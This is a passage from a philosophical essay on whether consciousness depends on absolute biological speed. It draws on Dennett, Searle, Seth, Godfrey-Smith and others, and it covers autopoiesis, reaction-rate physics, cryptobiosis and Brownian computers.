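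The neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás told Dennett that this couldn't work. A molecule may react very quickly, but its effect has to diffuse and be amplified before it can alter a spike, which uses up the time saved. Dennett accepts that his molecular argument is "inconclusive at best, and very likely forlorn".

Dennett's central example is two machines that run the same program, one about a million times slower than the other. Only the fast one can guide a body through the real world, so Dennett says we may call it "literally a mind" and withhold that term from the slow one. He denies that speed above some critical level has a "mysterious emergent effect". Slowing down the outside world, if that made sense, would work just as well as speeding up the machine.

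Dennett says a suitable program needs a machine that is "fast enough", and he sets no upper limit. His reasoning suggests, however, that a brain could also be too fast for its surroundings. An exact copy of a brain that ran faster would also forget faster, whereas a programmed computer can store a spoken syllable until the next one arrives. If someone ordinarily remembers unrehearsed words for about 20 seconds, a copy running a thousand times faster would lose them in 20 milliseconds, before the speaker had finished a syllable. Dennett's remedy for slowness is a faster machine, but the remedy here would be to speed up what the copy hears and sees. Neither problem shows that the copy's own states need any absolute rate.

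Dennett does not argue here about felt experience. He postpones consciousness to other work and accuses Searle of confusing it with meaning. Searle replied, in correspondence that Dennett quotes, that "control powers by themselves are irrelevant". On Searle's view, a robot that coped perfectly with the world might still be a zombie, a being with no experience. Dennett finds this a strange position for someone who calls the matter empirical, since nothing the robot did could count as evidence either way. He suggests that, on this view, perhaps only right-handed people's brains produce real minds, and left-handers merely behave as if they had them. Searle can answer this because he relies on physiology as well as behaviour. Left-handers' brains work much as right-handers' do, and similar causes have similar effects. But this answer gets weaker as the physiology becomes less familiar. If a brain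 had ordinary chemistry but ran at an extraordinary speed, the answer would not settle whether speed is one of the causes.

### Two flavours of biological naturalism

In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) divides biological naturalism into two "flavours". According to Flavour One, computers can't be conscious because they can't achieve some kind of sophistication that consciousness requires and that shows in behaviour or in the broad organisation of the mind, such as having a long-term memory. According to Flavour Two, a computer could match a conscious animal in all these respects and still feel nothing, because consciousness also requires some fine-grained process that the computer lacks. Schwitzgebel suggests reading Searle as Flavour Two, which fits the second outcome of the silicon story, and Godfrey-Smith as Flavour One.

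Schwitzgebel doesn't think either flavour can be ruled out, but he puts the burden of proof on those who hold them. He raises two challenges to Flavour Two. The first, from work with Jeremy Pober, is that the observable universe plausibly contains many sophisticated species made from different materials, and it would be a strange coincidence if only ours, or a few like it, were conscious. Searle can accept this, since he already allows for Martians full of slime, but Schwitzgebel says he must then explain why silicon is too different when slime is not. The same challenge can be extended to speed. Aliens with another chemistry would probably have nervous systems that ran at other rates, so anyone who insisted on human rates would have to explain what was special about them.

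The second challenge is that Flavour Two leaves consciousness with no important psychological role. If two creatures learn, talk, cooperate and plan equally well, and only one is conscious, it is hard to see what consciousness contributes. Searle would probably reply that it contributes a good deal in us, even if something else could do the same job. He imagines factory robots whose consciousness makes them better at delicate work but also miserable, so engineers design unconscious replacements that work just as well. Consciousness was useful in the first robots, but by allowing for such replacements, Searle concedes that nothing the robots did required it, which Schwitzgebel finds implausible.

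This second challenge is harder to answer for a requirement on absolute speed than for most biological requirements. If a brain and its surroundings both ran a thousand times faster, the brain's owner could still follow a conversation, catch a ball and remember yesterday. If the speed alone had removed the owner's experience, the loss would have had no effect on anything the owner could do. Dennett's kind of speed requirement avoids this problem because it concerns speed relative to the surroundings, and a mind that is too slow for its world does lose abilities.

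Godfrey-Smith fits less neatly into Flavour One than Schwitzgebel suggests. He thinks a nervous system may make only a fine-grained difference to intelligence but a large one to felt experience, so a machine might be intelligent and feel nothing. He also holds that systems doing exactly the same things, inside and out, can't differ in whether they are conscious. Searle's silicon patient doesn't contradict this principle, because in the second outcome the chips reproduce the brain's outputs for given inputs but needn't do what neurons do in between.

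Godfrey-Smith's principle covers an accelerated brain only if a process that takes a thousandth of the time is still the same activity. In that case, the fast brain must be conscious if the original is. But if a process's duration is part of what a system does, the two brains are doing different things, and the principle doesn't settle whether the fast one is conscious.

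## Does being alive require chemistry to run at a particular rate?

Some biological naturalists trace experience to the activity of staying alive. If staying alive requires chemistry to run at a particular speed, then on their view experience does too.

In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that an organism lasts even though its matter keeps changing, whereas a stone lasts because its matter stays where it is. The organism takes in food and oxygen, builds some of this into itself and gets rid of the rest. Jonas saw this as freedom, because the organism doesn't depend on any particular atoms, but also as need, because it can't stop exchanging them. Seth opens his positive case for biological naturalism with Jonas's remark that for an organism "to be going is its very existence".

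In the 1970s the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela gave a more exact account, which they called autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-production. The processes in an autopoietic system keep rebuilding the components that carry them out and maintain a boundary between the system and its surroundings. In a cell, the standard example, reactions make the molecules of the membrane, and the membrane keeps the reacting molecules together so that the reactions can continue. A car factory also has processes and walls, but it isn't autopoietic because it makes cars and doesn't make itself.

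Evan Thompson, who had worked with Varela, extended this to minds in *Mind in Life* (2007). He argues for life-mind continuity, the thesis that the organisation distinctive of minds is an enriched version of the one all living things share. When a bacterium swims towards sugar, for example, the sugar has meaning for it as food because the bacterium has to feed itself. Dennett replied that the "revolutionaries" who hold such views were "not really so revolutionary after all". In *Reply to Commentaries* (2012), Thompson complained that this was a familiar way of not taking a rival view seriously. In *The Metaphysics of Living Consciousness* (2023), Meincke goes further than Seth would and holds that life is experiential by nature, because organisms have purposes of their own.

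None of these accounts specifies a number of seconds. Jonas's organism has to keep going, but something can keep going very slowly.

### From prediction to metabolism

Seth's argument begins with perception. According to predictive processing theory, the brain guesses what is causing its sensory signals, compares the signals it expects with the ones it gets, and corrects the guess. Seth holds that the guess is what a person consciously perceives, and he calls perception a "controlled hallucination".

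The brain also makes guesses about the body, where control matters more than accuracy. A predicted value can serve as a target, and the brain adjusts the body until its signals match that value. For example, when someone stands up, their blood pressure has to rise briefly or they will faint. Seth suggests that emotions and moods are experiences of this kind of regulation, which would explain why they feel good or bad. He also suggests that prediction may have originally evolved to keep bodies alive, and that a formless feeling of being alive may underlie all other experience.

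Single neurons also have to regulate themselves to stay intact, and the spikes that Chintaluri and Vogels described in 2023 may help them do so. A neuron makes most of its ATP in compartments called mitochondria, where a chain of proteins passes electrons to oxygen. When the neuron uses little ATP, the chain backs up, and some electrons escape and form oxygen compounds that damage the cell. A spike makes the ion pumps use ATP, which gets the chain moving again. The same spike could therefore both signal other neurons and protect the neuron that fired it.

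This is why Seth thinks we can't cleanly separate the brain's material from the process that runs on it. Engineers design computers so that programmers can ignore how the chips work. But if a neuron fires partly to maintain itself, an account of its signalling that leaves out its upkeep will be incomplete.

Seth connects perception to metabolism through the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle. An organism can survive in only a small fraction of the states its matter could be in. According to the principle, it stays in those states by minimising variational free energy, an upper limit on how surprising its sensory signals are given its model of the world. Under some simplifying assumptions, this amounts to minimising prediction error. Seth proposes that the free energy involved in perception and the free energy that drives metabolism are, in some physical sense, the same thing,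 although he acknowledges that researchers still dispute what this means. If he is right, perception and a cell's upkeep are continuous.

Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes Seth's biological naturalism but thinks prediction is the wrong foundation for it. A male funnel-web spider could avoid surprises by staying in his den, but he would never mate. Seth had answered a similar objection by saying that organisms must let some things change so that others can stay the same. Godfrey-Smith replies that reproduction isn't a way of keeping things the same. He also points to corals that release their eggs and sperm into the sea. The timing can be good or bad, but the coral never finds out which, so good timing can't make its future sensations more predictable.

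The deadlines in these examples are all relative to something else. Blood pressure has to rise before the brain runs short of blood. A protective spike has to come before the harmful compounds build up, and if they built up a thousand times faster, a spike that came a thousand times sooner would still be in time. A coral has to release its eggs when its neighbours release theirs. Some deadlines depend on the surroundings. For example, gravity affects how fast blood drains into the legs, and it wouldn't change if the body sped up.

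The physics Seth draws on doesn't set an absolute rate either. The second law of thermodynamics implies that an organism left without energy will decay, but it doesn't determine how soon. Landauer's principle, which he also cites, sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit, about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules at body temperature, but doesn't specify how long the erasure takes.

Seth links life to time most directly in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, a Noema essay for a general audience. He argues that living systems must continuously resist decay, so what brains do is tied to continuous time in a way that algorithms are not. This argument requires repair to keep up with decay, which constrains the ratio of the two rates but not how fast either process runs.

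### A race between repair and decay

In *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, Montévil and Mossio (2015) argue that the theory of autopoiesis doesn't explain well enough what is special about the circular organisation of living things. The water cycle is also circular, with water moving from clouds to rivers to the sea and back, but it isn't alive.

Their answer is to separate processes from constraints. A process changes or uses up what takes part in it. A constraint affects a process without being changed by it, like a slope that guides a rolling ball. More exactly, something is a constraint on a process at a timescale $\tau$ if it meets two conditions:

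1. The process goes differently at that timescale because of it.
2. The features that make the difference are conserved at that same timescale.

An enzyme might convert 100 molecules a second and last about two days. (The example is theirs, but the numbers are illustrative.) Each reaction takes a hundredth of a second. At that timescale, the enzyme meets the first condition because the reaction might take centuries without it. It meets the second because, although it changes while it holds the molecule, it has returned to its original state by the end. Over a few days, however, the enzyme falls apart and the cell has to replace it. At that longer timescale, the enzyme is a product, and the constraints are the ribosomes, which assemble proteins, and the messenger RNA they read, because neither gets used up in making the new enzyme.

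The definition requires the enzyme to outlast the reaction it speeds up, which this one does by a factor of about 17 million. The reaction doesn't have to take a hundredth of a second, so an enzyme that needed a day for each reaction and lasted hundreds of years would also qualify. Even the remark about centuries is a comparison, because a reaction that takes centuries is useless to a cell whose other parts fall apart within days.

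Montévil and Mossio call a set of constraints closed if each one directly depends on another in the set for its production or maintenance, and each helps produce or maintain another. The set must also not split into two separate closed sets. The water cycle isn't closed in this sense because clouds and rivers don't constrain one another, and the sun and the ground drive the whole cycle from outside.

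Closure has to span several timescales. Some constraints must act faster than the cell produces them, as most enzymes do, while others must act more slowly. The enzyme alkaline phosphatase, for example, helps bones harden, which takes much longer than making the enzyme. In an adult mammal, these timescales run from a fraction of a second to a large part of its life. Speeding up every process by the same factor would keep the timescales in the same order, so a closed set of constraints would remain closed. Montévil and Mossio don't discuss this case, and their paper isn't about consciousness, but the conclusion follows from their definitions.

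A simple model, which is not theirs, shows how the race works. Suppose that a cell contains $E$ enzymes and $R$ ribosomes, which help to produce each other:

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = sR - \delta E \qquad\qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = pE - \mu R$$

Each ribosome makes $s$ enzymes a day, and each enzyme contributes to making $p$ ribosomes a day. Enzymes decay at the rate $\delta$ and ribosomes at the rate $\mu$, so on average they last $1/\delta$ and $1/\mu$ days. A ribosome therefore makes $s/\mu$ enzymes in its lifetime, and each of those leads to $p/\delta$ new ribosomes. The system can keep itself going only if each ribosome leaves at least one successor:

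$$\frac{s\,p}{\delta\,\mu} \geq 1$$

Suppose a ribosome lasts five days and makes 1,000 enzymes a day, while an enzyme lasts two days and contributes a thousandth of a ribosome a day. Each ribosome then leaves ten successors, well above the one needed to replace it. In a real cell, limited materials would stop the numbers from growing for ever. If both production rates and both decay rates become a thousand times higher, each ribosome still leaves ten successors, because the factors cancel. If only the decay rates rise by that factor, each ribosome leaves an average of 0.00001 successors and the system collapses.

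Organisms live at very different speeds. Some bacteria can double in about 20 minutes, while microbes buried deep under the seabed seem to take centuries or more to replace their own material. These rates differ by a factor of several million, far more than the thousandfold speed-up of an accelerated circuit. If all life is experiential, as Meincke holds, then either experience can occur at all these speeds or something other than being alive must limit the speeds at which it occurs.

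An organism's surroundings do put some limits on how slowly or quickly it can live. Radiation, for example, damages cells at a rate that doesn't depend on how fast they live, so an organism with extremely slow repairs would eventually accumulate more damage than it could survive. An organism that lived too fast would use up its food before it could find more. Both limits depend on the environment and would change if it did.

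### Can life stop and start again?

The psychologist Marc Wittmann thinks that living things relate to time in a way that no computer does. In a 2024 *Psychology Today* article quoted by Mind Matters (2024), he writes that a living organism is never the same from one moment to the next, while the parts of a computer always stay the same. Someone could in principle switch a computer off, keep it free of dust for a hundred years and switch it on again, and it could carry on processing data.

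Tardigrades are animals about half a millimetre long that often live in moss. When the moss dries out, many species curl up and lose nearly all the water in their bodies, and their metabolism falls below what instruments can detect. Biologists call this state cryptobiosis, or "hidden life". A drop of water can revive the animals after years. In 2014, Japanese researchers thawed a moss sample frozen since 1983 and revived tardigrades from it, and at least one went on to reproduce.

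Human embryos can also survive a long pause. Clinics store them in liquid nitrogen at −196 °C, and in 2025 a boy was born in Ohio from an embryo that had been frozen since 1994. A standard approximation for how reaction rates depend on temperature shows how complete the pause is:

$$\text{rate} \propto e^{-E_a/RT}$$

$E_a$ is the energy barrier the reacting molecules must overcome, $R$ is the gas constant and $T$ is the absolute temperature. For a barrier of 50 kilojoules per mole, a plausible value for a reaction in a cell, cooling from body temperature to that of liquid nitrogen slows the reaction by a factor of about $10^{25}$. A step that normally takes a second would take tens of millions of times the age of the universe. Reactions with higher barriers slow down even more, so their rates relative to one another also change enormously. This does not harm the embryo, because decay has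 stopped along with repair.

The dangerous part is getting into and out of this state. Ice crystals can destroy a cell as it cools, so embryologists add a kind of antifreeze and cool the embryo fast enough for its water to turn into glass instead of ice. Many tardigrades, by contrast, die if they dry so quickly that they have no time to prepare. During storage, natural radiation continues to damage an embryo's DNA while its repair enzymes can't work. But the dose is only about a thousandth of a gray a year, so it would take several thousand years to reach the several grays that are enough to kill most human cells.

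Someone who takes Jonas literally could say that a frozen embryo isn't alive, because it has stopped, and that it becomes alive again when it thaws. Others would say that it stays alive throughout, which would mean that an organism doesn't always have to keep going. Either way, the embryo can stop for decades and then continue, so the ability to survive a long pause doesn't distinguish computers from all organisms.

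Wittmann could fall back on the narrower claim that an active animal has to keep replacing its parts, whereas a running computer's parts stay the same. That is true, and cryptobiosis doesn't affect it. Nobody can dry out or freeze a human being and then revive them, but this seems to be because large bodies are easily damaged, and it is hard to see why that should bear on the nature of life.

These cases are evidence about life and only indirectly about experience, because an early embryo has no brain and nobody knows whether a tardigrade feels anything. If a conscious animal could survive the same treatment, the puzzle about a computation paused for 1,000 years would apply to it too. The natural answer is that the animal would feel nothing during the pause and its experience would resume afterwards. A biological naturalist can accept this answer, but not while also arguing that brains differ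 from computers because living processes can't stop.

### Why should upkeep matter to experience?

Even if life did need a particular rate, experience would need it too only if experience depends on life in the right way. In *Is biology necessary for consciousness?*, Reichert thinks that Seth never shows this. Reichert finds it plausible that brains perceive by making predictions, and that having a body to keep alive shapes human experience. But even if a single principle describes both perception and metabolism, it doesn't follow that perception has to come with metabolism in order to be conscious. Reichert asks why it should matter for consciousness that animals consist of cells that regenerate.

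Reichert adds that the principle is too broad because it applies to bacteria as well as brains. Seth doesn't think all living things are conscious, so he has to add something that brains have and bacteria lack. Reichert suspects this addition, perhaps a model of the world that the brain uses in perception, could be what matters for consciousness, and a computer might have it without being alive.

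Seth's article partly answers both points. He thinks the link between life and consciousness will look less arbitrary as scientists use features of life to explain features of experience, for example by using bodily regulation to explain why moods feel good or bad. On bacteria, he suggests that not every organism needs to combine many kinds of signal from the body and the world to survive. His first answer seems to me an incomplete reply to Reichert's question.

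The need to regulate a body might explain why feelings are good or bad in creatures that have feelings, but a robot can regulate its battery without obviously feeling anything.

Timescales make Reichert's question harder. A brain takes days or weeks to replace most of its proteins, while experience changes within a fraction of a second. By Montévil and Mossio's definition, most of the brain's enzymes and ion channels are constraints at the timescale of a single moment of experience, so they count as unchanging, much like the parts of Wittmann's computer. Animals given drugs that block most protein production for a few hours stay awake and can still learn, although they often fail to form lasting memories. So the rebuilding that gave autopoiesis its name can slow drastically for hours without any obvious loss of consciousness.

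Losing the energy supply, by contrast, affects experience quickly, since a person whose brain stops receiving blood passes out within about ten seconds. If self-maintenance affects experience from moment to moment, it probably does so through energy metabolism and not through the replacement of proteins. Seth could correctly reply that a cell living off its existing proteins is still alive, but then the rate of replacement matters only in the long run.

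Kleiner doubts that the properties Seth associates with life are unique to it, and points out that engineers already build AI systems that use predictive processing and the free energy principle, and that robots already have bodies. Kleiner thinks this leaves biological naturalists with a dilemma. If they base their theory on such properties, they may soon have to count some machines as alive. If they instead switch each time to whatever machines still lack, they are only filling gaps. *Diverse Intelligence*, another commentary on Seth, argues that hybrids of evolved and engineered material make it very unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on what could be conscious.

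Seth titled his 2026 reply to the 50 commentaries *The stuff matters*. His original article already allows for part of Kleiner's dilemma. He says there that a robot might need to maintain its energy supply and structure but still wouldn't produce itself. He also accepts that a machine that was alive in the relevant sense might be conscious. He would accept metabolism turning out to be a very fine-grained kind of functional organisation, because life would still matter. He leaves open what counts as a living system, and Kleiner wants a definition that doesn't rely on that undefined term.

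If being alive means self-production, speed alone wouldn't disqualify anything. A machine that rebuilt itself a thousand times faster than a cell does would be alive by that standard, as long as its repairs kept up with its decay. An accelerated analog circuit wouldn't meet the standard even at biological speed, because its transistors don't make more transistors.

Kleiner suggests defining biological naturalism as the claim that no single kind of formal description captures what makes organisms capable of experiences such as pain. By "formal description" he means any mathematical object, not just a computer program, so a list of rates, absolute or relative, would count as one. On this definition, running at the right rates could never be what makes an organism conscious, although a conscious organism might still need to run at those rates.

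## Does the molecular scale of metabolism fix its speed?

Self-production doesn't require parts of any particular size. In actual organisms the parts are molecules, mostly a few nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) across, and they work in water. Godfrey-Smith (2016), in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, argues that this is probably no accident, and that it matters for explaining experience. He doesn't argue that speed matters to experience. A view that ties experience to metabolism might also tie it to certain speeds, because things of that size in warm water can't move and react at just any rate, but this inference from his argument is weaker than it looks.

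### The molecular storm

Water molecules hit every larger molecule in a cell trillions of times a second. These collisions keep the larger molecules shaking, wandering and rearranging themselves without any outside source of power. The biophysicist Peter Hoffmann calls this the molecular storm. According to *Brownian Motors* (Astumian and Hänggi, 2002), a typical motor protein, which hauls cargo around the cell and runs on ATP, has between 10<sup>-17</sup> and 10<sup>-16</sup> watts of chemical power available. Its collisions with the water pass about 10<sup>-8</sup> watts back and forth, at least a hundred million times as much, so moving in a straight line should be about as hard for a molecule as walking in a hurricane is for a person.

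The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow the motor to run on this thermal power, but the motor can use its own small supply of energy to give the random motion a direction. Astumian and Hänggi explain one way to do this, using a particle on a track whose energy profile looks like the teeth of a saw. The particle starts in a valley, with a peak close by on its right and another further away on its left. When the teeth are switched off, thermal motion carries the particle left or right equally often. When they are switched on again, it slides down whichever slope it has reached into the valley below. Because the right-hand peak was closer, the particle has more often got past that one, so over many cycles it moves to the right, even against a force pulling it left. Fuel supplies the energy for switching the teeth on and off.

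Godfrey-Smith thinks much of what cells do works like this, by nudging random walks in useful directions. Biologists disagree about whether to call the molecules involved machines, but he sees this as a dispute about the word. The philosopher Daniel Nicholson thinks the word misleads. In *On being the right size, revisited* (2020), he points out that ordinary motors use energy to drive motion, whereas saw-tooth motors use it to restrain motion, and that a car engine shrunk to the size of a protein couldn't work.

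On whether metabolism could work at another scale, Godfrey-Smith relies on Hoffmann, who holds that devices can run entirely by themselves only at the nanoscale, because only there are chemical, electrical and thermal energies close enough in size to convert readily into one another. Thermal energy at body temperature is about 4 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules, and splitting one molecule of ATP releases roughly twenty times that. Lifting a half-millimetre grain of sand by its own height takes about 200 billion times the thermal energy, so nobody will ever see thermal motion lift one. Life couldn't have started among objects of that size, because nothing would have moved them in enough different ways.

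This argument is about how life began. In *Life's Ratchet*, Hoffmann (2012) argues that life had to start at the molecular scale if it started by itself. A designer could have avoided the molecular storm by using bigger parts, as human engineers usually do. Godfrey-Smith also allows that once life exists in its "chemically easy" form, someone might build artificial systems that maintain themselves in another way. He claims that life could hardly *arise* at another scale, and he deliberately avoids asking whether the laws of nature strictly rule it out.

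### From size to speed

Size affects speed most directly through random wandering. By the Stokes-Einstein relation, small things diffuse faster than large ones, and they also have less far to go. A ball of radius $r$ therefore wanders a distance equal to its own radius in a time of about

$$t \approx \frac{r^2}{D} = \frac{6\pi\eta r^3}{k_BT}$$

where $\eta$ is the viscosity of the water and $k_BT$ the thermal energy. The time grows with the cube of the size. In water at body temperature, a protein with a radius of five nanometres needs about 0.4 microseconds.

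Godfrey-Smith discusses Leibniz's thought experiment about a thinking machine enlarged, in proportion, until a visitor could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find only parts pushing one another and nothing to explain a perception. Godfrey-Smith replies that a watery mill at the scale of the cell would be very different, full of partly random motion that charge and shape steer in orderly directions. The formula implies, though he doesn't mention it, that the enlargement would effectively stop this motion, so Leibniz's visitor wouldn't see it. If a cell were enlarged a million times, to about the size of a mill, each protein would be a ball five millimetres in radius and would take around 12,000 years to diffuse that distance.

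Wandering brings molecules together, but most reactions also have to get over an energy barrier. An ion channel, for example, has to pass through strained, high-energy shapes on its way from closed to open. It waits until the storm happens to supply enough energy. The approximation used earlier for frozen embryos shows only how such rates vary with temperature. The Eyring equation, which Ruoff (2026), in *What Rate Theories Compute*, gives in a general form, estimates the rate itself. For a single molecule changing shape it is

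$$\text{rate} = \kappa\,\frac{k_BT}{h}\,e^{-\Delta G^\ddagger/RT}$$

The barrier height $\Delta G^\ddagger$ and the thermal energy $RT$ are both in joules per mole, and $h$ is Planck's constant. The factor $\kappa$ corrects for molecules that cross the barrier and fall straight back, and setting it to 1 ignores them.

At body temperature, $k_BT/h$ is about 6.5 trillion per second. If the barrier is 58 kilojoules per mole, or 22.5 times the thermal energy, the exponential factor is about one in six billion. The channel then opens roughly 1,100 times a second, with an average wait of just under a millisecond, which is realistic for a fast ion channel.

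Lowering the barrier by 18 kilojoules per mole, to 40, makes the channel open about a thousand times as often, even though its size, the surrounding water and the temperature stay the same. That difference is roughly the strength of one hydrogen bond between two water molecules. Raising the original barrier by the same amount makes the average wait about a second. So the molecular scale sets only an upper limit on the rate. Below that limit, the rate depends on barriers that evolution can adjust by changing a few atoms.

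For a large protein the real ceiling is well below 6.5 trillion per second, because friction with the surrounding water slows the movement of its parts. In 1940 the physicist Hendrik Kramers showed that when friction is high, the rate of crossing a barrier is inversely proportional to the friction. *Modern view of activated rate processes* (2026) notes that this can make the number in front of the exponential orders of magnitude smaller in solution. If it were a thousand times smaller for the channel in the example, a rate of 1,100 openings a second would imply a barrier of 40 kilojoules per mole, not 58, leaving less room to go faster. The measured rate alone isn't enough to distinguish the two cases. Ruoff warns that an accurate barrier isn't enough to determine a rate, and that a model can fit a rate accurately without having the right mechanism.

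Temperature also allows the speed of metabolism to vary a good deal. In *Understanding the temperature response of biological systems*, Jacobs, Voits and colleagues (2025) say that chemical reactions typically go two or three times faster for every ten degrees of warming, and an energy barrier of 58 kilojoules per mole gives a factor of about 2.2. With the same barrier, a reaction goes about 1,300 times faster at the boiling point of water than at its freezing point. No single organism could use that whole range, but different microbes together live across most of it.

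A cell has hundreds of reactions, and speeding up only one would upset its balance with the others. On paper, the equation allows a uniform speed-up. Lowering a barrier by 18 kilojoules per mole multiplies the rate by the same factor whatever the barrier's height, so lowering all of them by that amount would make every such reaction about a thousand times faster and preserve their relative rates. Proteins would also fall apart about a thousand times faster. Reactions that depend on diffusion would fall behind, because diffusion would not speed up as much, for the reasons given earlier.

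The saw-tooth motor does have a speed limit. Astumian and Hänggi switch their track about a thousand times a second, roughly the rate at which many motor proteins use ATP, and get a speed of about a micrometre per second. By their drag figures, the particle needs only about a microsecond to diffuse the length of a ten-nanometre tooth, which is well within the time between switches. If the track switched a billion times a second, the particle would move only about 0.2 nanometres before the teeth came back. It would nearly always slide back into the valley it had just left, and the motor would stall.

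Without thermal motion there would be no such limit. Astumian and Hänggi explain that friction far outweighs inertia for a very small swimmer, so without thermal noise, the distance it covers would depend only on the sequence of shapes it goes through, not on how fast it changes shape. Thermal motion makes speed matter because diffusion takes time. But the motor depends on how fast it switches relative to how fast it diffuses. If both were a thousand times faster, the motor would work as before and arrive sooner.

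### What experience is supposed to need

This bears on experience only if experience needs the molecular processes. Godfrey-Smith's case that it does starts from functionalism. He says a system's functional properties can be coarse or fine. A robot and a person can both learn and perceive in a coarse sense. He thinks a computer really does such things, though differently, whereas Searle thinks it merely simulates them. A living cell also maintains itself, controls its boundary, exchanges signals with its neighbours and changes slightly each time it does anything, while engineers build computers so that use changes them as little as possible. A neuron that receives the same stimulus several times responds differently each time, and Godfrey-Smith regards this as raw material for learning rather than as noise.

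He concludes that the functional profile an artificial mind would have to reproduce "includes living activity". He argues that we have no reason to think an ordinary computer could have experience relevantly like ours, but he leaves aside the stronger claim that it could have no experience at all.

It isn't obvious how much of the molecular detail this argument needs. Cells maintain themselves and change constantly through use, and the molecular storm is how they happen to do it. A self-maintaining system built from larger parts, which Godfrey-Smith allows might be possible, could do the same things without the storm. He would then have to say whether the random, watery character of metabolism matters in itself or only because it is the one known way to get living activity. The paper supports the second reading better, since its argument about scale is mostly about how hard it would be for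 life to start at any other scale.

### A computer that runs on thermal motion

Brunet and Halina (2020), in *Minds, machines, and molecules*, read Godfrey-Smith as saying that sentience, the capacity for experience, depends on the fine-grained activities of living things, specifically their scale, context and stochasticity (randomness). They treat these molecular details as criteria and reply that some existing machines meet all three. Their main example is the Brownian computer, which they say resembles metabolic activity in these respects and could serve as the basis for artificial intelligence.

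In an ordinary computer, a clock triggers each step, and engineers choose voltages high enough that thermal motion almost never reverses one. In a Brownian computer, thermal motion moves the machine from one step to the next. The physicist Charles Bennett, who developed the idea in the 1970s and early 1980s, used the enzyme that copies genes into RNA as an example. The enzyme moves along the DNA, adding matching letters one at a time to a growing RNA strand. Each addition is a chemical reaction that can run backwards, so the enzyme sometimes removes the letter it has just added. A surplus of raw materials makes forward steps more common than backward ones, so the enzyme eventually finishes the copy. Bennett showed that suitable enzymes could in principle carry out any computation in the same way, moving back and forth along a chain of steps with a slight bias towards the end.

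The size of the bias affects how long the answer takes. If the computer makes $f$ forward steps a second and each step releases energy equal to $\varepsilon$ times the thermal energy, its average progress is

$$v = f\,(1-e^{-\varepsilon})$$

steps per second, assuming that the bias makes backward steps rarer and leaves forward steps alone. Take a computation of a thousand steps and let $f$ be a million. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the computer finishes in about 1.6 milliseconds. With no bias at all it still reaches the end eventually, as long as it can't wander back past the beginning, but that takes about half a second on average. The two computers have the same scale, context and stochasticity, and one is about 300 times faster than the other. Speed isn't among Brunet and Halina's criteria, and the criteria don't determine it.

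If the criteria are right, something that isn't alive could meet them, but ordinary electronics don't. Scale alone wouldn't exclude a computer chip, since the smallest parts of a modern transistor are only nanometres across, but the chip is a dry solid designed to keep thermal motion from affecting the result. An accelerated analog circuit has continuous, somewhat noisy voltages, but it also has no water and no molecules diffusing through it.

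Godfrey-Smith has a fairly good answer to Brunet and Halina. A set of enzymes doing arithmetic in a test tube doesn't feed or repair itself or control its boundary, so it resembles metabolism in its molecular activity but doesn't do what metabolism does. It also has no point of view, which on his account requires sensing and action. Brunet and Halina claim only that such machines are candidates for sentience, and meeting three criteria is an undemanding standard for candidacy.

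His later position is closer to theirs, however. In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, a talk at New York University, Godfrey-Smith (2023) says that a conscious artificial system "might not have to be alive", although its hardware would need to be more like a nervous system than that of present computers. By then he was putting more weight on the brain's large-scale electrical rhythms. If an artificial system could have those rhythms without metabolism, the molecular storm would matter less than the 2016 paper suggests.

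### Would a faster storm do?

In a world with rescaled physics, a brain could have the same molecular storm, only faster. If the energy barriers and thermal energy both grow by a factor of $k$, the exponential in the Eyring equation stays the same, but $k_BT/h$ grows by $k$, and so does every rate. Neither Godfrey-Smith's argument about scale nor Brunet and Halina's criteria give any reason to deny that such a brain has experiences.

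An electronic copy of the brain slowed to exactly biological speed would match its rates but lack everything else on the list. So the view requires a certain physical regime, which has its chemical rates only because the constants of nature happen to have the values they do. Even then, the rates within a single cell vary widely, from reactions that take a tiny fraction of a second to reactions that take years.

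Speed can still be evidence of whether a system is living tissue. Under actual physics, diffusion prevents tissue from running uniformly a thousand times faster, so anything that follows a brain's dynamics at that pace almost certainly isn't tissue. Someone who accepts Godfrey-Smith's 2016 argument could reasonably take an accelerated circuit's speed as evidence that it has no metabolism. They would doubt that the circuit feels anything because it lacks metabolism, and they would have the same reason for doubt if it were slow.

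## Could the flow of ions, or the rhythms it produces, be the basis of experience?

Metabolism goes on in the liver as well as in the brain, so a biological naturalist who wants to explain why people feel things with their brains needs something that nerve cells do and most other cells don't. The obvious candidate is their electrical activity, which is also the activity most readily described by its speed. Ion channels open within about a millisecond, and researchers describe brain rhythms in hertz, or cycles per second. If any version of biological naturalism ties experience to an absolute rate, it is probably one based on electrical activity.

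### The inrush of positive ions

In 2014 Norman Cook, Gil Carvalho and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio traced minds back to the membranes of single cells, in *From Membrane Excitability to Metazoan Psychology*. Oliver Sacks, Damasio and colleagues put the same idea to the neuroscientist Christof Koch in an open letter, *Oliver Sacks, Antonio Damasio and Others Debate Christof Koch*. They point out that every living cell has a boundary and a metabolism, so these alone probably can't explain where minds came from. They look instead to excitability, the ability of some cells to sense a stimulus and respond to it within several milliseconds.

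Excitable cells, including single-celled animals, sensory cells, neurons and muscle cells, respond by opening channels that let positive ions pour in. Sacks and colleagues suggest that this inrush signals danger, above all a torn membrane that lets in seawater. They think the inrush itself is the key to a cell's "awareness" of its surroundings, and that neuroscientists overlook its biological significance when they treat it, as they usually do, as a means of passing a signal along the cell. An animal's awareness would then arise when billions of such cells act together, though Sacks and colleagues leave it to others to work out how.

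They think the inrush of ions is much more likely to matter to perception in the thin fibres of most nervous systems than in the squid's giant fibre, which Hodgkin and Huxley studied. A spike changes the ionic content of the thin fibres by about 10 per cent, but that of the giant fibre by only one part in 100,000. They describe the squid figure as a change in the voltage gradient, but it must refer to the ions inside, because the voltage swings by about a tenth of a volt in both kinds of fibre.

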